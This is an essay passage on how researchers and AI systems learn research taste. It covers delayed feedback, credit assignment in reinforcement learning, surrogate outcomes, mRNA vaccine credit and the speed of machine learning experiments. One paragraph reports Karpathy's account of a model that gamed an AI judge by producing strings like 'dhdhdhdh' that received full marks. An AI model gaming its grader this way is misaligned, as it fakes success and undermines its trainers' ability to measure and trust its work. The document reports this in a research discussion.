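Professions with reliable experts mostly get fast feedback, but fast feedback is not necessary. Insurance analysts may wait years to learn which policies lead to claims, yet Shanteau lists them among the real experts. Their cues are stable and their cases numerous, so the delay slows their learning without making it unreliable. Researchers in a slow science could also develop reliable judgement if its good projects looked much alike from one decade to the next.

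Plenty of feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement. Stockbrokers see accurate prices every minute, but this doesn't make them good at choosing stocks. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet according to Michael Lewis they gave too much weight to how a player looked. If some of a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training data, a machine learning researcher who tests a new training recipe every hour will get a precise score each time, but she will learn to prefer the recipes that memorise best.

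### Making research kinder to learners

A learner can learn from other people's experience. Researchers identified the cues that neonatal nurses used, confirmed them at a second hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. Nanda's advice to learn from a mentor applies the same idea to research. But a blood test had shown which of the nurses' hunches were right, and nobody has a comparable test for a mentor's hunches about research directions. The student may therefore learn valid cues or only the mentor's habits.

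According to Denrell's summary, friends and bosses also expose us to things we would otherwise avoid. A student whose supervisor assigns her to a direction she had written off will gather evidence she would never have sought. This works only while the two disagree, because a laboratory whose members share the same bad first impression has nobody to correct it.

Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately building kind environments. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a random process play out many times instead of describing it to them, and people then correctly answered probability problems that they usually get wrong. A student could learn from such a simulation how often a good research direction fails by chance, but not which directions are good, because a simulation of research outcomes can contain only what its designer already believes about them.

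Written predictions help with a different fault. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that people become overconfident by attending to evidence for the answer they already favour, so writing down the relevant evidence before choosing should reduce the bias. Klein's "premortem" applies a similar idea to plans: team members imagine that their project has been a disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman stayed confident in his assessments of officer candidates even after statistics showed that they predicted performance poorly, which is a good reason to keep a written score. However, a prediction log does not produce new outcomes or show how projects the researcher did not run would have turned out.

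Another reply is to rely less on intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of mechanical rules. The rules were better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. Much of their advantage came from consistency. When Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses, the models' diagnoses of new cases were usually more accurate than the clinicians'. A simple formula fitted to a mentor's past ratings might therefore sort project ideas better than the mentor does. But such rules need a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions, and choosing a research agenda offers none of these.

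None of these remedies shows how rejected options would have turned out, so somebody has to try them. *Cautious Exploitation*, a paper on how organisations search, distinguishes how beliefs change with evidence from the deliberate policy of exploring options that currently look worse. A learner can change either. In the earlier example, suppose she commits to three projects in the new direction and abandons it only if their total is negative. That takes three failures in a row, so the share of learners who have rejected the better direction at that point falls from one half to one eighth.

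If the direction had been a bad one, with payoffs of +1 or −2, staying with it would have lost her 0.5 on average for each extra project. Denrell and March make the general point that slower learning protects good options that start badly but also keeps people working on bad ones. The main reason to do an early project in a doubtful direction is the information it brings, so the project is worth more if she has many years left to use what she learns.

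*Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker whose information becomes more precise with each opportunity accepted and drops back to a baseline after any rejection. If research works this way, a laboratory that leaves an area loses much of the information that would have helped it judge the next idea there, so returning later may be harder than staying.

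Funders can test their judgement by supporting some rejected proposals at random. Suppose accepted projects succeed 30% of the time and rejected ones would succeed 20% of the time. By the standard used earlier, telling these rates apart takes about 290 projects of each kind. A funder that supported 30 random rejects a year would need about ten years, plus the wait for the last outcomes. The rejected projects would need the same funding and equally good staff, or the difference in success rates would again partly reflect resources rather than judgement. A single researcher will never run 290 projects she thinks are bad ideas, so she can use this method to check her opinion of a few directions but not to measure her taste.

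## Crediting single decisions for the outcome of a long research programme

A funder that supported 290 rejected proposals would learn whether its selections were good overall, but not which decisions inside each project made it work. A research programme contains hundreds of decisions, from the choice of topic to the choice of a control, and often ends in a single verdict on all of them. Credit assignment means working out which decisions deserve credit or blame for a later result. Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) defines it as estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influenced an outcome.

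### How reinforcement learning passes credit back

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions and receives rewards along the way. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then until the end, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In a research programme, nearly every reward before the last is zero, so without discounting every decision has the same return, the final reward.

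Improving an agent requires knowing the advantage of each action, which is the expected return after that action minus the average expected return from the same situation. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which the first move alone decides whether the agent gets the reward. The later moves in a successful run deserve no credit, even though the run was perfect, because any other moves would have led to the same reward. A single success does not show which moves affected the outcome.

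The Monte Carlo method estimates the value of a decision by averaging the final results of many runs. The average is unbiased, but single results vary a great deal. Temporal-difference learning instead updates the value of an earlier decision from the agent's own estimate at the next step, without waiting for the final result. Those estimates vary less than final results, but if they are wrong, the agent learns the error.

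Suppose the doctoral student's pilot study on arithmetic mistakes works, and projects at this stage succeed 60% of the time. She wants to know how good the decisions behind the pilot were. If she waits for the project to finish, its result, counted as 100% for success or 0% for failure, typically misses the 60% rate by 49 percentage points. If she instead uses her own estimate of the project's chances, and that estimate is 50%, she misses by 10 points every time. She would have to average the results of 24 finished projects to bring the typical error from waiting down to 10 points. With fewer projects, her biased estimate is typically more accurate.

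Both methods get worse as the delay grows. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that temporal-difference learning can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the number of steps between action and reward. The reason is easiest to see in the simplest version, where each run passes information back one step. The first run changes only the value of the last decision, the second reaches the decision before it, and each pass hands on only a fraction of the correction.

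Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. The agent keeps a record of its recent decisions, and each new surprise updates all of them, with less weight on older ones. Richard Sutton's lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe the mechanism as a short-term, fading memory. If the weight falls by a factor of 0.95 per step, a decision 10 steps back keeps 60% of the credit that the latest one gets, and a decision 100 steps back keeps

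$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. The last 14 decisions share about half of all the credit. This suits a game in which recent moves usually matter most. In research the choice of topic comes first, so a fading trace would give almost all the credit for a successful programme to whoever ran the last experiments.

### One verdict on 200 decisions

If a programme involves 200 decisions and ends in success or failure, its outcome provides at most 1 bit of information, or an average of 0.005 bits per decision. It provides a full bit only if success and failure were equally likely beforehand. If 20% of programmes succeed, the outcome provides 0.72 bits on average. Even if exactly one of the 200 decisions mattered, identifying it would take $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. The researcher would need at least eight programmes whose outcomes each provided a full bit, and few people finish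 that many long programmes in a career.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar arithmetic to language models in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). During pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) and immediately sees the right answer. Ord estimates that each token provides no more than 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets no feedback until it finishes a whole attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the feedback amounts to less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model needed around a million output tokens for tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, which would mean less than one bit per million tokens. He quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman's point that one bit a month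 would be a slow way for models to learn to run month-long projects.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made the same complaint in Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away*. He called reinforcement learning "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, training reinforces every token in those three, including any wrong turns. Over enough attempts these errors in credit cancel, since wrong turns are more common in the failures. But someone with few attempts is left with the errors, which is the high variance of the Monte Carlo method again. Karpathy thinks people learn differently, by going back over a solution and judging which parts went well.

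Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and give little indication of how much it does learn. Scores for partial success could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. He also notes that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom is.

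*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds a reply on that last point, starting from the fact that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten training steps, which is practically impossible with pretraining. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than giving it a single reward per attempt, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. To explain this, the essay speculates that most of the bits in pretraining concern the wrong goal, while a reward for success supplies very few bits that all concern the task. Those few bits are enough when the pretrained model can already do the task some of the time and needs only a small adjustment, but not to teach it something from scratch, such as a language.

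Applied to research taste, the reply implies that the value of feedback depends on how much the learner already knows. If a model has learned most of what good researchers know about choosing directions by reading their papers, a modest number of verdicts might improve its taste. If it has not, a few bits per programme won't supply the rest. The essay also assumes, in a footnote, that the reward measures exactly what the trainer wants. This is reasonable for a maths answer, but the few bits in a verdict on a research direction partly reflect luck and fame.

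A second reply concerns the trend. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated from OpenAI's benchmark data that it typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on scaling are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. A fixed inefficiency, however large, would also not make progress slow down as training grows, although the inefficiency per token does increase with longer tasks. These exchanges concern how much compute a verdict takes, not the years it takes to reach a verdict on a research direction.

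### Spreading the reward over earlier steps

When a reward comes only at the end, one remedy is to move it earlier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a neural network on complete runs to predict the final return at every step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction, so a step that raises it is rewarded immediately. A correction at the end accounts for any difference between the prediction and the actual return, so each run's total reward stays the same and the best policy does not change.

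Here is how this could work for a programme that eventually succeeds. The forecasts are invented.

| Event | Forecast of success afterwards | Credit in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Before she picks a topic | 15% | |
| She picks a topic | 20% | +5 |
| The pilot study works | 50% | +30 |
| A rival publishes a similar result | 35% | −15 |
| She redesigns the main experiment | 90% | +55 |
| Other researchers adopt the result | 100% | +10 |

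The credits add up to 85 points, the difference between the first forecast and the final success. The method also separates luck from choice, because the rival's paper gets its own entry instead of counting against the topic.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the method on artificial tasks and on 52 Atari games. In one task, an agent on a grid had to walk to a bomb and defuse it for a large reward at the end, although each step towards the bomb brought a small penalty and each step away brought a small reward. Their method learned faster than all the alternatives at every delay they tried, and its advantage grew as the delay lengthened. The Atari results were mixed, with higher final scores than the baseline on 29 games and lower scores on 23. The method did considerably better on four games that the researchers had singled out for their long delays.

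They also warn that a poor forecast creates spurious rewards, and that even an accurate forecaster may credit the wrong step. Once an experiment has succeeded, the outcome can be predicted without knowing who chose the topic, so the early choice that caused the success can get no credit. They reduce this problem by giving the forecaster the changes between consecutive steps instead of full descriptions of each situation.

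The harder problem for research is how to get the forecaster. In the table, the topic earned 5 points only because the forecaster rated it above an average topic, and that is the judgement the student wanted to learn. A network can learn to forecast Atari scores from the 200 million frames used to train on each game, but nobody has a comparable stock of complete research programmes with every decision recorded.

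### Milestones and extra rewards

A supervisor who cannot forecast success can still reward progress, for example with praise for a working pilot or a finished draft. In reinforcement learning this is called reward shaping, and the safe way to do it is to give each situation a score $\Phi$ and pay the agent for changes in the score:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after an action. Without discounting, the payments over a run add up to the final score minus the starting one. An agent that goes forward, back and forward again collects nothing extra, so the best policy stays the same. If a supervisor pays for milestones and never takes anything back, a student can profit by submitting many thin papers.

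Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that shaping leaves the original late reward in place, so learning can still be very slow. In one of their tests, only the first two of 20 moves affected the outcome. Their method found the right moves far faster than three kinds of shaping, even though the researchers built the shaping scores from the rewards their method had redistributed.

Karpathy describes a model that he and his colleagues trained using another language model to judge its steps. The model suddenly earned perfect scores on its maths problems. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into strings like "dhdhdhdh", to which the judge gave full marks. The developers could train the judge to mark that string as wrong, but he expects the next judge to give full marks to other wrong answers. Milestones that depend on human reviewers' approval have a related weakness, since the scores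 NeurIPS reviewers gave to accepted papers barely predicted citations.

Developers can also combine a single verdict on a whole run with step-by-step comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first as too coarse to pick out decisions and the second as noisy. Its method sets the mixture for each step by how unlikely the model's own response was, on the theory that unusual responses mark the critical decisions. It had the highest average success rates among the methods compared on two benchmarks, one of simulated household chores and one of online shopping. Unlike a long research programme, both kinds of task have a clear finish within one session. A researcher's most important choice may also have felt routine at the time, in which case its unusualness would not identify it.

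### Going back to the branch point

An experimenter can estimate what one decision contributed, without a forecaster or milestones, by restoring everything to the moment before it, choosing differently, and letting both versions run to the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, explains that if both branches start from the same state and follow the same rules afterwards, the average difference between their results is an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect.

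The estimate applies only to the way the programme continued. A daring choice may look bad if a weak agent carries on from the branch point and cannot exploit it, when a stronger agent might have shown that the choice was good. Zhang also warns that feeding an agent the text of its earlier work does not restore its full internal state, or the websites and files it was using. Repeating the same branch several times shows how much results vary when the decision stays the same.

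Whether branching is practical depends on how long each run takes. By the standard used earlier, detecting that a decision raises the chance of success from 20% to 30% takes about 580 runs, half with each choice. At five minutes a run, one machine finishes in two days. At a month a run, the same machine needs 48 years, though 580 machines could finish in a month. These figures are for one decision, and a programme may have 200.

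Software makes this possible for the part of research done on a computer. A laboratory can save an agent's code, data and notes and restart from that point repeatedly. It cannot restore the rest of the scientific world, where rivals publish and readers decide what to use. The laboratory can therefore use branched runs to find which decision raised a test score, but that score is only a proxy for eventual research value.

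Without reruns, the evidence may be compatible with opposite answers about which method is better. Zhang proves this with an example that translates easily to research. Suppose that half of a laboratory's projects use method A and half use method B, that the researchers choose between them by some feature of the material they never write down, and that every project succeeds. Perhaps A would have worked on every project and B would have failed on the projects that used A, which makes A better by 50 percentage points on average. Or perhaps B would have worked on every project and A would have failed on the projects that used B, which makes B better by the same margin. The laboratory's records would be identical in both cases, and a million more projects of the same kind would not distinguish them.

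### When an early measure can stand in for the outcome

Medical researchers and economists face the same delay when they test treatments, and they have worked out when an early measure can replace a late one. Let $A$ be the choice, $S$ the early measure and $Y$ the final outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate, which in its simplest form is

$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S).$$

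This condition means that once we know the early measure, also knowing which choice somebody made doesn't help us predict the final outcome. We can judge a research direction by a project's two-year results if the direction affects the project's eventual value only through those results, but not if directions with identical two-year results tend to differ in eventual value.

A single measure seldom meets this condition, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several:

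1. In older records that contain both early measures and final outcomes, they estimate the expected outcome for each combination of early measures.
2. In a new experiment, they wait only for the early measures and use them to predict each person's final outcome.
3. They take the average difference in predicted outcomes between the two groups as the long-term effect.

"The Surrogate Index" (Athey et al., 2019) uses short-term outcomes to predict a treatment's long-term effect. In a job-training experiment in California, employment rates in the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the full nine years of data. As in temporal-difference learning, the estimate is more precise because a prediction varies less than the outcome it replaces, but a wrong prediction biases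 the estimate.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two requirements besides the surrogate condition. The choice has to be as good as random in the new experiment, given what the researchers know about the participants, and the link between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Both are doubtful for research directions, because good laboratories choose different directions from weak ones and fields change between the old records and the new choice.

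Companies that run online experiments have tested the surrogate index more often than anyone in science could. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) checked it on 200 tests at Netflix. If Netflix had launched every change for which the index showed a significant gain, the two-month results would have supported 79% of the launches. The index would also have missed about a third of the changes that the two-month results supported. Outcomes in science often take much longer than two months.

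*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways the surrogate condition can fail. The early and late outcomes may be confounded, or the choice may affect the late outcome without going through the early one. Either can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the early outcome but harms the late one.

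Cardiologists encountered this paradox in heart attack survivors. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial selected patients in whom one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had improved the proxy but more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could also trigger fatal rhythms. The extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, so even a strong correlation between a proxy and an outcome does not make it safe to choose by the proxy.

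Early citations fail the condition less severely, because knowing that a paper is highly novel still helps predict its total citations once the early count is known. Machine learning researchers can test directly whether small training runs meet the condition for large ones.

### Which decisions earned the credit for mRNA vaccines

The first vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery, succeeded in large trials in 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech's reduced cases of Covid-19 by about 95% and Moderna's by about 94%. At least three lines of earlier work went into both:

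- Modified bases. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, found that ordinary synthetic mRNA inflames immune cells, and reported in 2005 that swapping one of its building blocks for a modified version largely prevents this.
- Delivery. Pieter Cullis and many others spent decades developing fatty particles that carry genetic material into cells. The first drug of this kind won approval in 2018.
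- The target. Barney Graham, Jason McLellan and their colleagues worked out, on an earlier coronavirus, how two small changes hold the spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise.

The value of the 2005 discovery took 15 years to become clear, and the proxies of the time suggested it was low. The university had demoted Karikó in 1995, when her mRNA work was not winning grants. One important decision was small and had quick feedback. Karikó and Weissman included transfer RNA, another natural form of RNA, as a control. It is rich in modified bases, and it did not inflame the cells. The choice of control helped determine the programme's outcome, but it would not have done so if Karikó had not kept working on mRNA and others had not worked on delivery.

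The simplest way to share the credit is to ask what would have happened without each contribution. If the vaccines needed both the modified bases and the particles, removing either would have left no working vaccine, so each appears to deserve 100% of the credit. Game theorists avoid this double counting with the Shapley value, which averages what a contribution adds over every order in which the contributions could arrive. If we ignore the spike protein and assume that modified bases are useless without the particles, the shares depend on how well a vaccine with the particles and ordinary bases would have worked.

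| Efficacy with ordinary bases | Share for modified bases | Share for delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 48% | 25% | 75% |
| 95% | 0% | 100% |

The middle row is based on a vaccine from the German company CureVac, which used ordinary bases, similar particles and the same spike changes. The vaccine had an efficacy of about 48% in its 2021 trial. This is the closest available rerun from the branch point, but several things differed at once. CureVac used a dose of 12 micrograms, against 30 for Pfizer and BioNTech and 100 for Moderna, partly because ordinary mRNA is harder to tolerate. Its trial also ran when new variants had largely replaced the original virus. If the variants explain most of the gap, the share for modified bases moves towards the bottom row, but if a better dose was not possible without modified bases, the share moves back up.

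The 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine went to Karikó and Weissman for their work on modified bases in mRNA. The committee had good reasons, but someone learning taste from prizes would see all the credit go to one of the contributions to mRNA vaccines.

The total credit to divide among the decisions is also uncertain. Britain gave its first Pfizer dose on 8 December 2020 and its first dose of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses no synthetic mRNA, on 4 January 2021. Without mRNA vaccines, Britain's vaccination campaign might have started four weeks later with a less effective product, or the Oxford vaccine might have arrived sooner with more money and attention. If there had been no pandemic, the same decisions in 2005 would have been no worse, but they would have produced a much smaller return by 2020.

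## How fast feedback arrives in machine learning and in other sciences

Many machine learning experiments are programs, so a researcher can copy one, change a single line, run both versions and compare the results. Nobody can rerun the development of the mRNA vaccines from 2005 with one decision changed. If learning research taste depends on how much feedback researchers get, machine learning should be one of the easiest sciences in which to learn it.

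### An experiment every five minutes

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, published a loop in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model:

1. The agent edits the one file that defines the model and how it trains.
2. The model trains for exactly five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU).
3. A fixed program measures the model's error on held-out text, in bits per byte.
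4. The agent keeps the change if the error fell, discards it if not, and starts again.

AutoResearch, a system that Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio contrasted with academic research, runs about 12 experiments an hour on one GPU, or about 100 overnight.

In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and cut the error from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, which found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. One GPU running five-minute experiments would complete only 576 in two days, so the longer run probably used a different setup. Karpathy had already tuned his training code by hand for months, but the agent still found adjustments he had overlooked, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck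 in AI research*.

Feedback in this loop arrives in five minutes and has few of the usual defects. The agent finishes 137 experiments in under 12 hours, while the doctoral student would need 46 years to finish the 137 projects that could show whether she chooses well. The agent can run the same change 16 times and average the results, which takes 80 minutes and cuts the noise to a quarter. It can avoid confounding by holding everything else in the file constant, and it can later test an option it rejected. At $2 per GPU-hour, which Epoch AI gives as the general industry rate, 700 five-minute experiments cost about $120.

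One bias remains. A change that slows a model's early progress but helps it later will lose a five-minute contest, much as a highly novel paper does badly on a two-year citation count. (Whether the winners of small contests also win large ones is a separate problem.)

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for better models that companies had used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because his agent is a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. Both sides may be right. If so, machine learning had dense feedback on small experiments long before automated systems could use it well, and the systems improved because they started with more knowledge.

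### Runs that take months

Larger models take much longer to train. The table shows how many results a year a laboratory would get from each kind of run if it did them one after another. The times for the last four come from Epoch AI.

| Training run | Time | Results per year |
|---|---|---|
| One *autoresearch* experiment | 5 minutes | about 105,000 |
| Small model at the level of GPT-2, after the 20 changes | 1.8 hours | about 4,900 |
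| The original transformer (2017) | 3.5 days | 104 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 15 days | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 89 days | 4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95 days | 4 |

A frontier laboratory that trains one flagship model at a time gets feedback about as many times a year as the student who finishes three projects. The wait has also been growing, as the training time of the largest language models has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth their cost, and expects the trend to reach that limit around 2027.

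Full-scale results also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4.5 is 40,000 GPUs running for 90 days, or about 86 million GPU-hours. The 700 small experiments would have needed about 58 GPU-hours.

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The remainder includes experiments at many scales, synthetic data and unreleased models, and nobody outside these companies knows the share for experiments alone. OpenAI's remainder was about $4.5 billion, enough to buy a very large number of small runs, so if feedback is scarce, it is scarce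 for larger experiments.

Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some of the exploration. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If Denain and Wu are right, a company can also get labels from experiments its rivals paid for.

### Training on tens of thousands of results

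The most optimistic view of research taste concerns AI systems that learn from far more experiments than any person sees. It appears in a LessWrong forum thread started by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. One comment there, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, argues that the best human researchers learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as very good ones, although their brains and experience are nearly the same. If such small differences have such a large effect, human taste is probably far from any limit.

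A reply, probably by Greenblatt, suggests how to train research taste. An AI system would learn to predict the results of experiments, then use those predictions to choose which to run, skipping any whose result is nearly certain. The reply says that training people on "tens of thousands of experiments" is very hard, but that the results are fairly clean feedback for AI systems. It adds that training for very good taste may be somewhat tricky.

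Someone who ran one experiment every working day for 40 years would see about 10,000 results. The five-minute loop produces that many in five weeks on one GPU. By the information measure that Ord applied to reinforcement learning, 700 pass-or-fail results with 20 successes provide about 130 bits, the same amount as the outcomes of 180 research programmes of which one in five succeeds.

But those bits all concern one training file. They improve taste more widely only to the extent that the results of old experiments help predict those of new ones. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one AI researcher says that past experiments give limited guidance on future directions, and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get at choosing experiments. Researchers could test how much past experiments help by training a system on a laboratory's experiments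 up to some date and checking its forecasts of the later ones.

The Tastularity comment also defines taste as how much a researcher learns per experiment, which excludes the choice of problem. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of experimental taste, defines it similarly, so a model with twice an expert's taste reaches the expert's score in half the time on the same hardware. The benchmark supplies the problem, so it doesn't test problem choice either.

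### Quick experiments in slower sciences

Drug developers can also run quick experiments, using robots to test a hundred thousand compounds against a protein within days. The industry has relied on such screening since the 1990s, yet in 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Tighter regulation and better existing drugs explain some of the decline. But a compound that binds to a protein in a dish may still fail in patients, so these quick results can be poor evidence of which compound will become a medicine.

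Developers spend months or years checking a promising compound in the laboratory before they can try it in patients. Chemists first made the leukaemia drug imatinib in 1992, doctors began the first trial in 1998, and US regulators approved it in 2001. The process took nine years even though the drug's benefits were unusually clear. But the eventual feedback shows whether patients get better, which is much closer to the value of the work than most labels in science.

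Particle physicists have even more data. The Large Hadron Collider can produce about a billion collisions a second, but CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, approved the machine in 1994 and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson 18 years later. Together, the recorded collisions gave physicists one answer about whether the particle, which was proposed in the 1960s, exists.

Mathematicians don't have to build equipment to test a proof, and they usually find out fairly soon whether it is right. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Reviewers found a gap within months, Wiles and Richard Taylor closed it in September 1994, and the finished proof appeared in 1995. Some proofs take longer to confirm. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2014 he and his collaborators completed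 a version that a computer could check.

It can take much longer to learn whether a theorem matters outside mathematics. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct a function from its totals along straight lines. Allan Cormack solved the same problem independently in the early 1960s, with X-rays in mind, and the first patient had a CT scan in 1971, 54 years after Radon's result. Radon's proof was correct from the start, but he could not have learned from it that the result would be useful in medicine. Mathematicians therefore get good feedback on their proofs but very little on their choice of theorems.

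### What a loss curve shows

Machine learning also gives fast feedback on experiments but not on the choice of topic. The student can see within hours whether a change to her experiment helped by looking at the loss curve, which plots the model's error during training. She can't use it to judge whether arithmetic mistakes were a better topic than stored facts, because loss doesn't measure the value of a topic. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy chose the metric, and the agent's 700 results don't show whether cheaper training of small models was the best use of those two days. *TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, compares choosing a topic to picking a mountain, and choosing experiments to deciding how to climb it.

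AI companies often have a goal close to a number, such as a lower error for the same compute. An idea that achieves this is useful by the company's own standard, even before other scientists adopt it. For such work, the delay between getting a correct result and knowing it is valuable might shrink from decades to the time until the next large training run. That would give machine learning an advantage over mathematics in judging some research directions, as well as experiments.

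Fast experiments give machine learning less of an advantage than they seem to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model. A flagship run may also combine dozens of new ideas, so its result shows only their combined effect, and a company has to pay for more runs to learn what each idea contributed. The metric may also be a poor choice. If a team spends two years raising a benchmark score that turns out not to matter to users, each experiment along the way will have looked like a success.

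### Researchers on compute and waiting

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster AI research would go if each colleague had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, but there was no extra compute for experiments. The copies would do 900 times as much mental work. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

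If thinking became almost instantaneous and the experiments stayed the same, a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments could go only twice as fast. A 20-fold speed-up would require waiting to take up no more than about 5% of the project's time. So the optimists either thought that waiting was a small part of research or expected better thinking to reduce the number of experiments needed. Some did mention needing fewer experiments. One suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that the AI copies might pick more of the valuable ones.

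The researchers said that small experiments, by contrast, usually took longer to code than to run, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Forethought acknowledges that five people from the interviewers' own networks are a small sample, but the point about coding looks right in hindsight.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers. They said that choosing a research direction took relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's productivity. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two predicted that by then AI agents would turn plain descriptions into working experiments, but the others thought this too optimistic or uncertain.

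The two optimists were closer on coding. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) reports that staff at leading companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. It also notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced people solve in hours or days, so AI systems have not fully mastered even the skills that get the most feedback. Faster coding also doesn't shorten a 90-day training run. As coding takes less time, waiting for results and choosing what to run take up a larger share of the remaining research time.

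Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a path from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves. One said that a model "really good at coding" is almost already very good at machine learning research. That would follow if research were mostly coding and small experiments. The academics in the sample were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier companies. This may be because the two groups do different kinds of research, but the companies also have an interest in the optimistic answer.

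In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the original authors judged the results. The agents ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments without trouble and proposed hypotheses like the authors' own first ideas, but they did not substantively answer either question. They settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had seen this problem in trial runs and required a minimum period of exploration. Plenty of feedback from experiments did not stop the agents from pursuing the wrong approach, though two cases are too few to show how common this is.

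### Research without a score

Some machine learning research doesn't even have a metric that gives quick feedback. Karpathy doubts that progress on tasks with objective metrics will carry over smoothly to tasks without them. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said, according to The Decoder.

Much AI safety work is softer in this sense. Baig and colleagues describe proposing and evaluating safety research ideas as hard to verify. They score models by how often the models agree with experienced researchers, whose judgements are noisy labels. An AI system trained on those labels would quickly learn to imitate the researchers' opinions.

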